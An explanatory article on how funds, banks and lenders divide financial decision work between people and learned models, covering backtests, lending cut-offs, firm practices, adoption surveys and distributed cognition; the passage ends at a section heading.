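# How people and machine learning models share the work of financial decisions

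## What work goes into a financial decision, and which parts can a learned model do?

Investment funds, banks and financial advisers decide which securities to buy, whom to lend to and how much money to commit. For most of their history, people did this work themselves with the help of formulas and, later, spreadsheets. Many firms now hand part of it to learned models, which are programs that get their rules from data instead of from a programmer. A learned model may be a small scoring program that turns a loan application into a probability of default, or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can read the news and place orders. A financial decision has several parts, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

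### From data to monitoring

A fund considering shares in a retailer first gathers the company's accounts, its past share prices and news about it, and removes the errors. It analyzes this data to produce measures such as sales growth or how closely the shares follow the market. It then forecasts a result, such as a return of 3% over the next quarter. Next, it decides whether to buy and then how much, which depends on the risk and on what else the fund owns. It often splits the purchase into small orders, because a large order pushes up the price. After buying, it monitors the holding and decides when to sell. A bank that lends to the same retailer follows the same steps. It collects a credit record, estimates the chance of default, accepts or refuses the application, sets the amount, pays out the loan and monitors the repayments.

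Trading firms often build a separate model for each step. *Algorithmic Trading Review*, a survey from University College London with market figures from 2011 and 2012, describes the five usual models. One forecasts prices, one measures risk and one estimates trading costs. A fourth combines these three and sets the amounts, and a fifth places the orders. At that time most of the industry's effort went into cleaning data and early analysis, while people supervised the later stages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue that designers of any automated system can automate gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each to a different degree, and that doing so changes the work left for people.

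Today's language models can carry out nearly every step of a financial decision. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) gave six of them market readings, a portfolio, and prices and news for 56 large US stocks, and let them issue orders after every fifth trading day. The models followed instructions well. Adding one line to the prompt that asked for 30% cash in uncertain or worsening markets cut the share of one model's portfolio held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. The models were less good at picking stocks. Their average decision ranked at the 54th percentile against random picks from the same sector on the same day, where 50 means no skill. These were small and mid-size models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

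Language models are also weak at choosing position size. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, examined 6,400 closed positions in cryptocurrency futures, most of them taken with simulated money at live prices. The models' median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, was five in both the calmest and the most volatile sixth of markets, although volatility differed almost sixfold. The share of positions forcibly closed at a loss rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth to 4.3% in the most volatile. Leverage did change with a risk setting that users chose. The older design at least gives the job of sizing positions to a risk model built for it.

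### Learned models, written rules and theory

A hand-written trading rule can be very short. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of crossing moving averages, where a trader owns a stock whenever its average price over the last *m* days is higher than its average over a longer period of *n* days. Anyone who reads that rule can explain why it led to a purchase.

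A theory-based model gets its form from an argument about how markets work. The best-known case is the Black-Scholes formula of 1973 for the price of an option. A call option, in the simplest version, is the right to buy a share on a set date at a set price, the strike. With share price S, strike K, time T in years, risk-free interest rate i and volatility σ, the call is worth

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−iT)·N(d₂), where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (i + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

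N is the cumulative normal distribution. The derivation assumes that the share price moves randomly with constant volatility and that traders can hedge continuously at no cost. Under those assumptions, any price other than the formula's would offer a riskless profit. The formula goes wrong because real volatility is not constant.

A learned model can learn to price options from past prices. Hutchinson, Lo and Poggio (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities via Learning Networks*, trained networks on two years of simulated daily Black-Scholes prices, and the networks recovered the formula well enough to price and hedge options outside the training data. On real S&P 500 futures options from 1987 to 1991, the networks did better than the formula in many cases. But learned models need a great deal of past data, which rules them out for new or thinly traded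 products, and the formula almost always does better when the behaviour of the underlying price is well understood. Milyushkov (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Algorithms Outperform Traditional Models for Option Pricing?*, found the same pattern. On simulated prices with some noise added, the formula's mean squared error was 0.0095 and a simple neural network's was 0.057, but the formula had a strong advantage because it had generated those prices. On market data, learned models did better in several cases, but the sample was 1,087 options on one company, Apple.

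In practice, people combine theory with learning from data. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) describes networks trained first on theoretical prices and then on market data. Theory can also supply a model's inputs. In *Learning to Detect Symbolic Failure*, Huang, Cheng and Lu (2026) looked for departures from Black-Scholes in 2.6 million option contracts. Decision-tree models that kept the specialists' measures scored 93.8%, compared with 72.3% for a method that first compressed the data into abstract features.

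### Backtests, overfitting and opacity

Before risking money, a firm usually runs a backtest, a test of a trading or forecasting rule on past data. A backtest can mislead because of overfitting, which means fitting the noise in past data so closely that the model predicts new data badly. Overfitting can happen without machine learning. For example, someone who tries many values of *m* and *n* in the moving-average rule and keeps the best pair may have picked one that did well only by luck.

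Bailey and colleagues calculated how high a Sharpe ratio to expect from luck alone. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return, here on an annual basis. Suppose a researcher tests N worthless strategies on *y* years of data. The expected Sharpe ratio of the best one grows with N and stays below √(2 ln N / y). With ten strategies and one year of data, it is 1.57, which would impress many investors even though the true value is zero. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions is almost sure to find one with a ratio of 1 by chance. Ten candidate lengths for the moving averages give 45 pairs, although neighbouring pairs behave alike, so they amount to fewer than 45 independent versions.

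A backtest can also use information that was not yet available at the time of a trade. Wang tested a rule that buys after good earnings headlines and sells short (bets on a fall) after bad ones. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he let the rule use each headline only after the minute it was published, it lost 0.067%, because 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed.

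Language models add another source of leakage, because their training text may include what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak, whose shares rose by as much as 318% during the next trading day. A model trained on later coverage can "forecast" that jump from memory. Wang measured the effect by asking a language model how stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Good backtest results for years covered by a language model's training text are therefore weak evidence of skill.

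Even a model with a clean backtest can be opaque, meaning that its builders or users cannot say why it produced a given output. *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), a book by Christian Borch, draws on more than 200 interviews and describes firms whose models now generate trading strategies in ways that can be hard even for their designers to understand. Lenders face the same problem and are more closely regulated. Statistical tools can rank the inputs that mattered most to a credit score. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) finds that language models can put such a ranking into words but should not replace the tools that compute it.

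### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction and judgment to explain what would be left for people if forecasts were perfect. Prediction uses known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment, in the paper's narrow sense, means working out what each action would be worth in each situation. A bank that is certain a payment is genuine approves it, but a bank that is unsure also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer or approving a fraudulent payment. A fraud score doesn't include either amount.

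In their model, the decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff is unknown until someone spends time working it out, which is the job of judgment. If the safe action is the default and nobody does this work, even a perfect forecast has no value, because the decision maker chooses the safe action whatever the forecast. When someone does do the work, a forecast saves effort because there is no need to think through situations that will not arise. Better prediction then usually makes judgment more valuable, unless the decision maker judges so quickly that every situation would have been worked through anyway.

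In finance, a model can do some of the judgment that the economists assume only people can do. A bank with records of what it recovered from past defaults can also fit a model to those losses, and so predict part of the payoff. People still decide how much a given loss matters to the bank and contribute facts that never reached the data.

### Hard and soft information

Banking research distinguishes hard information from soft. In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2018) call information hard when it comes as numbers, is easy to store and send, and means the same to people who weren't there when it was collected. Income and past repayments are examples. Soft information, such as an impression from an interview or the reason behind a lawsuit, is difficult to codify and loses value outside its context. A loan officer can score a borrower's honesty as 3 out of 5, but that score is hard information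 only if every other officer means the same by a 3.

Hard and soft information lie on a continuum, and firms keep trying to turn soft information into hard information. In the nineteenth century, American credit agencies collected local opinion and rumour about merchants and reduced it to two published ratings, which let sellers give credit to distant strangers. The agencies kept the detailed reports in their offices and charged extra to see them. Those reports predicted business failures better than the ratings did, so the ratings had lost some useful information.

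Language models can do more of the work because they can read text that older scoring programs had to ignore, though like any model they can't use information that nobody recorded. They are less reliable at turning text into a score than at reading it. *LendNova* (2026) notes that language models working from a prompt are often inconsistent and poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 borrowers given a 20% chance of default do default. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model predicted loan outcomes better when its prompt included a conventional machine learning model's prediction.

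### One applicant, two limits

A small loan shows how these pieces fit. For each dollar lent, the bank gains r in interest if the borrower repays and loses L if the borrower defaults. With default probability p, the expected gain is

(1 − p)·r − p·L,

which is positive when p is below r/(r + L). With r = 0.10 and L = 0.60, the limit is 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%. A learned model puts an applicant at p = 20%. The bank would lose an expected 4 cents on the dollar, so it refuses.

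Now the loan officer learns in conversation that the applicant's sister will guarantee part of the debt. If that cuts the loss on default to 0.30, the limit rises to 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The applicant's probability of default is still 20%, so the loan now has an expected gain of 2 cents and the bank should lend. The officer kept the model's p and changed only L. The model's p has to be calibrated for this to work, because a score that only ranks applicants correctly can't be compared with a limit of 25%.

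The officer can be wrong. If the guarantee is worthless, the bank is back to losing 4 cents. Since the bank gains only 2 cents when the guarantee holds, the loan makes sense only if the guarantee holds in more than two cases out of three.

### Four ways to divide the work

The bank can arrange the same decision in four basic ways.

- The model advises and a person decides. The officer sees the 20%, knows about the sister and approves. If the model recommended refusal, the approval is an override, a decision to depart from the model's recommendation. This is the plainest case of a human in the loop: a person must approve, or can change, the output before it takes effect.
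- The person's view is an input and the model decides. The officer enters the value of the guarantee, and the program applies the limit. Discretion does not vanish here, it moves to the keyboard. Liberti and Petersen cite a bank whose officers kept entering new values until the system approved the loan, and so learned where its cut-offs lay.
- The bank sorts cases between them. A program might approve everyone below 5%, refuse everyone above 30% and send the rest to an officer. The applicant at 20% gets a hearing. Another at 31%, with a guarantee that covers nearly the whole debt, never meets anyone who could ask about it.
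- The model acts and a person supervises. In one of the two systems that Barton and colleagues studied, language models traded real cryptocurrency for 3,505 user-funded accounts over 21 days, with a decision about every five minutes. The owners set five sliders and wrote instructions. They could not have approved each trade.

A firm can divide the work between people and AI differently at each step, but the steps depend on one another. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an economic model in which a person does each step alone, does it with AI or leaves it to AI. When AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, which saves more labour the longer the chain is. In a fund, this also means that a wrong figure in the retailer's accounts can pass through the analysis, the forecast and the choice of position size before anyone checks, and the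 person then sees an ordinary order to buy shares.

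## How do funds and banks divide the work today?

Funds and banks in 2026 mostly use models to read, score and test. People decide whether to commit money, or they set the rules under which a program commits it. People choose the investments in a discretionary fund, whatever tools they use, while models choose them in a systematic, or quantitative, fund under rules that people set. A lender with thousands of small applications works more like a systematic fund. Most public accounts of these arrangements come from executives speaking to clients and conference audiences, and outsiders have checked few of them.

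| | Discretionary fund | Systematic fund | Consumer or small-business lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Company filings, news, the team's questions | Decades of prices and other data | Application form, credit record, bank transactions |
| What it returns | Summaries, objections, draft memos | Trading signals and, once live, trades | A probability of default |
| Who may change the output | Analysts and the portfolio manager | Researchers, before a signal goes live | An underwriter, in cases the program refers |
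| Who approves | The portfolio manager, for each investment | An investment committee, for each signal | Risk managers, through cut-offs; an underwriter for referred cases |

### In a discretionary fund, the model assists

Suppose a team at a discretionary fund is thinking of buying shares in a retailer. A language model receives the retailer's filings, recent news and the team's notes. It returns a summary, a list of questions or a case against the purchase. The analysts can correct or discard any of this, and the portfolio manager, who is responsible for the money, approves the trade.

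When the hedge fund firm Citadel introduced an AI research assistant, its technology chief at the time, Mr Subramanian, said, "We don't want PMs [portfolio managers] offloading their human investment judgment to AI", AI Street reported. In October 2026 Citadel executives said that the firm encourages its investment teams to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to form investment theses. But some Citadel teams have also built AI versions of themselves that can do research independently, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which draws on a Business Insider report. A manager who starts with finished research from one of these AI versions may not have formed a view before reading it, as a manager who writes a thesis and then asks AI for objections has.

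Man Group, a London-listed firm that runs both kinds of fund, uses agents for company analysis. An agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps with tools, such as searching files or running code, without a person prompting each one. The firm's agents reduce the information about a company to a small set of key questions. Antoine Forterre, its finance and operating chief, said in June 2026 that people remain involved and that this kind of analysis takes 80% less time, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). The figure is the firm's own and does not measure the quality of the analysis.

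There is less evidence on how BlackRock, the largest asset manager, divides the work. In *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, a feature that covers the firm, Mannix (2026) describes agents in a similar supporting role, analysing investments, risks and portfolio choices for human managers. Quants are specialists who build mathematical or machine learning models for trading, investment or risk management.

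### In a systematic fund, people approve the signal and not the trade

Man Numeric, Man Group's systematic stock-picking unit, has given the fullest public account of a workflow that uses AI agents. Its system, AlphaGPT, looks for trading signals, which are rules that turn data into forecasts of which shares will do well. Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager there, explained the steps in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*.

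1. The system receives data sets along with material about how the firm does research.
2. It states a hypothesis and an economic reason to expect the effect.
3. It writes the code and runs a backtest. It may not reverse the hypothesis after seeing the result, a rule that also binds human researchers.
4. Researchers review every step, with the help of a log in which the system records its reasons, and developers read the code line by line.
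5. A signal that passes the investment committee's thresholds goes into live trading.
6. Monitoring tools compare live results with the backtest and track how fast the signal loses its value.

Fang says that people stay in the loop throughout, but AlphaGPT finishes its backtests before anyone sees the output, so people review completed work. After they approve a signal, it feeds into trades that nobody approves individually. WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* reports that Gary Collier, Man Group's technology chief, has also said that human committees vet strategies from AI agents.

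The unit had begun using the system by July 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) appeared. Hedgeweek reports that, by Fang's count, the committee had approved several dozen of the system's signals for live trading. The approvals show that the committee accepts such work, but the count would be more informative alongside the number of ideas the system had tried.

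As with the moving averages, more attempts mean more lucky backtests, and the system can produce a research idea in minutes instead of days. Suppose a committee requires a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years of data. A worthless strategy's measured ratio varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√10, or 0.32, so it has roughly a 0.08% chance of passing by luck. If a researcher tries 20 independent worthless ideas, the chance that at least one passes is under 2%. If an agent tries 2,000, it is about 79%. The committee therefore has to count the attempts the agent discarded and raise its threshold to match. Forterre says Man Group's agents search 40 years of data, which makes a worthless strategy far less likely to pass by luck, provided that markets in the 1980s behaved enough like today's.

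Quants disagree about whether agents are good at the first step, finding the idea. Fang says AlphaGPT suggested ideas his team had not considered, and that a reader could probably not tell its signals from a person's. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London quantitative trading firm, told Hedgeweek in November 2026 (*No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*) that agents can't generate ideas effectively because their training text contains few examples of good research and many of bad research. He finds them most useful for exploring and implementing ideas from experienced people. He also says that signals developed with AI often improve a backtest far more than live trading, even when researchers correct for multiple tests and keep future information out of the backtest.

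Fang and Taylor may both be right about their own firms. Man Numeric gives its system a lot of the firm's own research material, which a general-purpose model would lack. Old data can also be hard to buy. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs systematic equities at Jupiter Asset Management, says his team has collected data live for 20 years and so knows exactly what it would have had on any past day. Backtesting on such records avoids one common way that future information leaks into a test.

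### Bridgewater's artificial investor

Bridgewater Associates, a large American hedge fund firm, has gone further and lets a model write the investment logic. For decades the firm ran what it calls an expert system, in which people worked out rules for how economies and markets affect each other, and computers applied them. In July 2024 it started a $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for its decisions (Basak, 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*). While preparing the fund, the firm planned for people to keep control of risk and have a manual "kill switch", according to The Wealth Advisor.

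Bridgewater's current statements are stronger. The firm writes in *AIA Labs* that it is building an "artificial investor" to match or exceed experts at everything investors do, and that its systems now manage billions of dollars. In a legal disclosure, *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools*, it states that AI tools generate the investment logic of its AIA Labs Macro Strategy. The tools will also make some investment and allocation decisions directly, once Bridgewater has judged that this use and its oversight meet the firm's obligations. The firm does not say in the disclosure who carries out the oversight or at which step.

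凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (November 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, gives a different impression by listing Bridgewater with JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citadel among firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. This is consistent with the disclosure if people approve the rules AIA writes before any money moves, but not if "directly" in the disclosure means that no person approves. To find out, a client would have to ask whether a person approves the rule, the portfolio or the order.

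Bridgewater describes a more familiar arrangement in its main fund, Pure Alpha, where AI tools help human investors do research faster. One tool, which the firm presented in May 2026, completes hours of exploratory research in minutes. But in June 2026 the firm's researchers wrote that even the simplest parts of an investor's job are surprisingly difficult for language models, and that they had to train models specially to filter information. So Bridgewater's claim to run an artificial investor doesn't imply that an ordinary chatbot could do the job.

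At least one manager, the Swiss firm Smart Wealth, says it has removed people from the point of decision. Angelo Calvello describes the firm in Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* (August 2026). Its agents forecast prices and build the portfolio, and they descend from neural networks of the early 2000s, not from language models. Calvello is an unpaid adviser to the firm, which gave him access but means he is not a fully independent observer. He adds that most managers who told him they used agents were using them for efficiency, not for autonomous decisions.

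### At a lender, people decide mostly in advance

Procedures vary by lender, but when someone applies online for a consumer loan, a model typically estimates the probability of default from the application form, the credit record and sometimes the applicant's bank transactions. A program compares that probability with cut-offs, checks fixed rules such as a minimum income, and approves the application, refuses it or refers it to an underwriter, the employee who assesses loans. The underwriter can ask for more documents, reduce the amount or override the recommendation, usually with a written reason and only up to a certain loan size, but can't change the model. Risk managers choose the cut-offs, and at larger banks a separate team tests a new model before it goes into use.

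Much of the human judgment therefore goes into setting the cut-off. The bank in the earlier example could lend up to a default probability of 14.3%. If its borrowing costs rise and its gain on each dollar repaid falls from 10 cents to 8, the limit becomes 0.08/0.68, or 11.8%. Once a risk manager lowers the cut-off to match, the program refuses every applicant between the two limits, including one at 13% whom it would have approved the day before, and nobody reads their files.

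People do more of the work in small-business lending because more of the information is hard to put into numbers. A loan officer may visit the shop, ask why last year's sales fell and write an assessment. A scoring model rates the accounts and the repayment record, and a language model can draft the memo for the person or committee that decides on loans of that size.

### A research team of agents

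In most of these arrangements, an agent does one analyst's work and one person reviews it. Zhu, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *FundaPod*, propose an architecture in which several agents study the same company separately and a human portfolio manager adjudicates their disagreements. It works in this order:

1. The manager asks for a memo on a company. A planning program works backwards from the memo to the data it requires and lists the tasks.
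2. Ordinary programs fetch filings, prices and news, and store each item with a record of where it came from. Language models extract the key figures in a fixed format, and a checking program rejects malformed results. If the sources are too poor, the job stops here.
3. Agents with different investment styles, such as a value investor and a macro strategist, each write an analysis. They do not see one another's work.
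4. A master agent compares the analyses and lists disagreements and gaps. It doesn't pass one agent's reasoning to another.
5. The manager reads the disagreements, follows claims back to their sources and decides what to adopt.

The styles come from public material such as shareholder letters and interviews. A language model turns this material into a description with fixed fields, including risk profile and preferred evidence. A user can edit the description before the agent starts work.

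The agents work separately to avoid an informational cascade. If a second analyst sees the first one's conclusion and follows it, the second analyst's own evidence never reaches the manager, and ten matching opinions may contain only as much information as one or two. Zhu and colleagues also cite experiments in which most of the benefit of debate between language models came from combining independent answers, while further rounds of debate could reinforce errors.

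Keeping the agents apart stops them from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake. Suppose each of n forecasts has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error variance of their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging five forecasts cuts the variance by 80% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If all the agents run on the same language model and read the same stored evidence, the reduction could easily be closer to 16%. A wrong sales figure in the shared store would reach every agent, and because they would all agree on it, the list of disagreements would not include it. The manager could trace the figure to its source but would have no particular reason to do so.

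The design would move the manager's effort from collecting evidence to weighing it. If the value investor recommends the retailer because the shares are cheap and the macro strategist rejects it because consumers are spending less, the manager has to decide which consideration matters more over the fund's holding period. So far the support for the design is a case study and a comparison of memos the team produced to pitch the chipmaker Nvidia, with and without an agent in the style of Warren Buffett. Neither shows whether managers choose better investments this way.

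### How many firms use AI, and how well they understand it

The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 26, 2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warn that the mix of firms and the scope of the survey changed between editions, so part of the rise may be due to which firms answered.

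The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about agents. A firm could report several kinds.

| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents in use | 80% |
| Support for people's decisions | 80% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with little human involvement in real time | 2% |

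Two percent of the 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. The question was only about agents, and conventional programs have placed orders and scored loans for years, so people do not necessarily do the rest by hand.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a global survey by the University of Cambridge with a similar result. About four in five firms are deploying AI at some level, mostly in back-office work such as software engineering and data management. Among respondents at large institutions, 76% found it hard to measure the value of the AI they had deployed. Both surveys rely on firms' own reports.

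Many firms only partly understand the AI they use. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of users had only a partial understanding. The 2026 edition of the Bank's survey asked about systems from outside suppliers. According to 凤凰网, 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The two surveys asked different questions, so these figures do not show that understanding has declined. Outside suppliers now provide 53% of the systems that firms consider highly material, up from 35% in 2024. A bank that buys its credit model may have nobody on staff who built it, so its underwriters and risk managers depend on what the supplier tells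 them.

In the full survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

### What happens to jobs in finance

The main estimate of how this shift affects pay comes from *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production* (Abis and Veldkamp, 2024), which separates data work (collecting and structuring data) from analysis work (turning the data into knowledge that investors can use). The paper uses hiring and wages in investment management to estimate how much each contributes under older methods and under machine learning. The results suggest that labour's share of the income from knowledge work may fall from 44% to 27%, with a corresponding gain for the owners of data. Total pay would stay the same if the income from knowledge work grew by 63%, since 0.27 × 1.63 is 0.44. The data come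 from before ChatGPT, when machine learning models could do far less of an analyst's reading and writing than today's agents can.

The public evidence about analysts and traders in 2025 and 2026 is mostly opinion. Bloomberg Government's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Ken Griffin said generative AI raised productivity but fell short at finding market-beating returns. Lichtenberg's *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage.’* (2026) reported that by May 2026 he had changed his mind about AI and said he was "depressed" about its effect on society. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) found that traders, who were talking about their own jobs, expect to stay in work for a while because agents might go rogue and clients value human relationships. CFA Institute, which sets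 exams for analysts, argues in *AI in Asset Management* (2026) that analysts still have to interpret incomplete information and challenge assumptions, even if a model can pass those exams.

Fang expects mechanical work to become less valuable and the ability to ask good questions to become more so. That fits the workflow he describes, in which the system writes the code and people review it. It leaves open how many reviewers a fund needs, and where they will learn to judge research if junior analysts no longer do the mechanical work.

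## What does the theory of distributed cognition add?

Distributed cognition is the theory that thinking can be a property of a whole system of people and tools, and that researchers should study it at that level. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, developed it in the 1980s while watching navigators on US Navy ships. His method traces what happens to information as it passes from one person or program to the next, which a list of who does which task leaves out. The theory also bears on where a fund's reviewers will learn to judge research, because on the ships Hutchins studied, the people who checked a job had usually done it themselves.

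### Fixing a ship's position

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, dates the idea to November 1980, when he spent most of a day on the navigation bridge of a ship bound for Seattle. Near land, a navigation team works out the ship's position about every three minutes.

1. Observers on the two sides of the ship sight landmarks through a telescope and read each bearing, a direction in degrees, from a scale.
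2. They speak the three digits over an intercom.
3. A recorder writes the digits in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter turns each number into a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross.

The direction of a lighthouse thus becomes a number, a spoken phrase, a log entry and a pencil line. Nobody on the team works out the position alone, so Hutchins takes the team and its instruments as his unit of analysis. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he repeats his charge that cognitive science made a "fundamental category error" by crediting the individual mind with abilities that people have only when they work with others and with tools.

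A good tool can remove the need for a calculation. To find a ship's speed, the navigator uses dividers to measure on the chart how far it moved in three minutes, then holds them against the yard scale. If the distance is 1,500 yards, the navigator drops the last two zeros to get a speed of 15 knots. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, but the navigator doesn't have to know that.

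Information also gets lost as it passes from one person to another. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, note that a bearing may be only three digits to the observer, while the plotter has to recover the direction it stands for. An observer who reports 235 instead of 135 may not notice that the new direction is 100 degrees away from the landmark, but the plotter probably will. Two lines on a chart give a position even if one is wrong, but three lines form a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes the triangle bigger. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high error rates on the ships they observed, yet the teams caught and corrected nearly all of the errors themselves.

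Seifert and Hutchins argue that a person can catch an error only if they can see it, know how the work should go, have attention to spare and look at the work from an angle that makes the error stand out. Navy careers help people learn how the work should go. Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting, so a plotter who sees a bad line can guess what the observer did wrong. If agents take over the work of junior analysts, a fund's future reviewers won't have that experience. Seifert and Hutchins do not consider such a career path essential. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for errors, though the evaluator has normally done the same jobs earlier.

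### How a cockpit remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies the method to an airliner preparing to land. As the plane slows, the pilots extend slats and flaps, movable parts that let the wing carry the plane at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight.

On an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, a display might show a weight of 121,600 pounds. One pilot finds the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet. The card lists 227 knots for a wing with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128. That pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Ten or fifteen minutes later, when they are much busier, they can change the wing's shape as the needle nears each marker.

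Speed bugs are markers on the airspeed dial that let a pilot see whether the needle has reached a given speed, instead of having to remember a number, read the dial and compare the two. Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and that the bugs don't improve the pilot's own memory. A complete theory of what goes on in pilots' heads would not explain how the cockpit does this. Hutchins had observed more than 100 flights, but he describes a standard procedure and doesn't measure how often crews get it wrong.

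*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) turns this work into a research programme with two principles. Researchers should treat everything that works together to produce a result as one thinking system, even if the parts are far apart. They should also count activities such as moving objects and passing information between people as thinking, along with handling symbols inside a head. Thinking can then be spread across a group, between people and the things around them, and over time, as when pilots set the bugs before the busy part of a landing.

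The programme is also useful for design. When aircraft makers replaced the round airspeed dial with a digital tape, they removed features that pilots relied on. Pilots had seldom thought of their speed as a number and had instead looked at where the needle stood relative to the speeds that mattered. According to Hollan and colleagues, the designers had not studied how pilots used the dial, and one later cockpit reproduced the old dial on a screen. A bank that replaces a loan officer's file with a score could likewise remove something officers rely on if nobody has watched how they use the file.

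### One trade, medium by medium

In *From dissonance to resonance*, Beunza and Stark (2012) followed a trade closely enough to apply Hutchins's method to it. They spent three years visiting the trading room of a large investment bank in New York, which they called International Securities. Its merger arbitrage desk bet on whether announced mergers would go through. When one company offers to buy another, the target's shares usually trade below the value of the offer because the deal might fail. A trader who buys the shares earns this gap, called the spread, if the merger is completed.

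On the evening of March 26, 2003, Career Education, a vocational training company, announced that it would buy a competitor, Whitman Education. The next morning the desk's senior trader, whom the study calls Max, and his two colleagues prepared a trade. The table shows how the information moved from the announcement to the order. The descriptions of the media come from Beunza and Stark, and the last column examines each medium as Hutchins would.

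| From one medium to the next | How the form changes | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' presentation to a memo | Oswald, the junior analyst, listens and writes down the payment, legal terms and closing date | Tone, and whatever he thought irrelevant |
| The memo to a spreadsheet row | Two traders type in the figures separately, to catch slips; one word can mark the main thing to watch | The reasoning, and the lesser risks |
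| Past mergers to a database | Max classifies each deal by a fixed set of characteristics | Anything that has no field |
| Rivals' opinions to the spread | Their trades move the share prices, which give one percentage | Who traded, and why |
| A broker's impression to a phone call | The broker says that "no one's really hedging it" | How much of the market he could see |
| The desk's opinion to an order | A price and a number of shares | How sure the traders were |

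Whitman's shares opened at $13.95, which left a generous spread of 10%, and Max offered $13.60 for 10,000 shares. At noon the spread was still 10%, which worried him because it meant that rival traders either knew of a problem or had not noticed the deal. The desk searched a news database for anything it had missed and found nothing. Then the junior trader phoned the broker, who said no other professionals seemed to be active in the shares. Max concluded that the spread did not reflect his rivals' opinions and ordered another 10,000 shares. The merger went through on July 1, and the desk made an annualized return of 17%.

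Some of the information losses in the table are useful. The spreadsheet let three people follow 32 deals at a glance because it left so much out. A loss does damage when nobody can recover the missing information when it is needed. The spread did not show who the traders behind it were, and the phone call recovered a little of that information. The broker could have been wrong, and one profitable trade is little evidence of how often he was right.

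Oswald was also one of the media. When Max saw weak summer sales on a chart of Whitman's business, he asked whether that was normal, and Oswald told him it was because of the school holidays. If a language model had written the memo, the table would have as many rows, but nobody at the desk would have listened to the presentation. Max could have asked the model his question, but he would have had to judge the answer without a colleague who had heard the presentation.

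### A trading room arranged for disagreement

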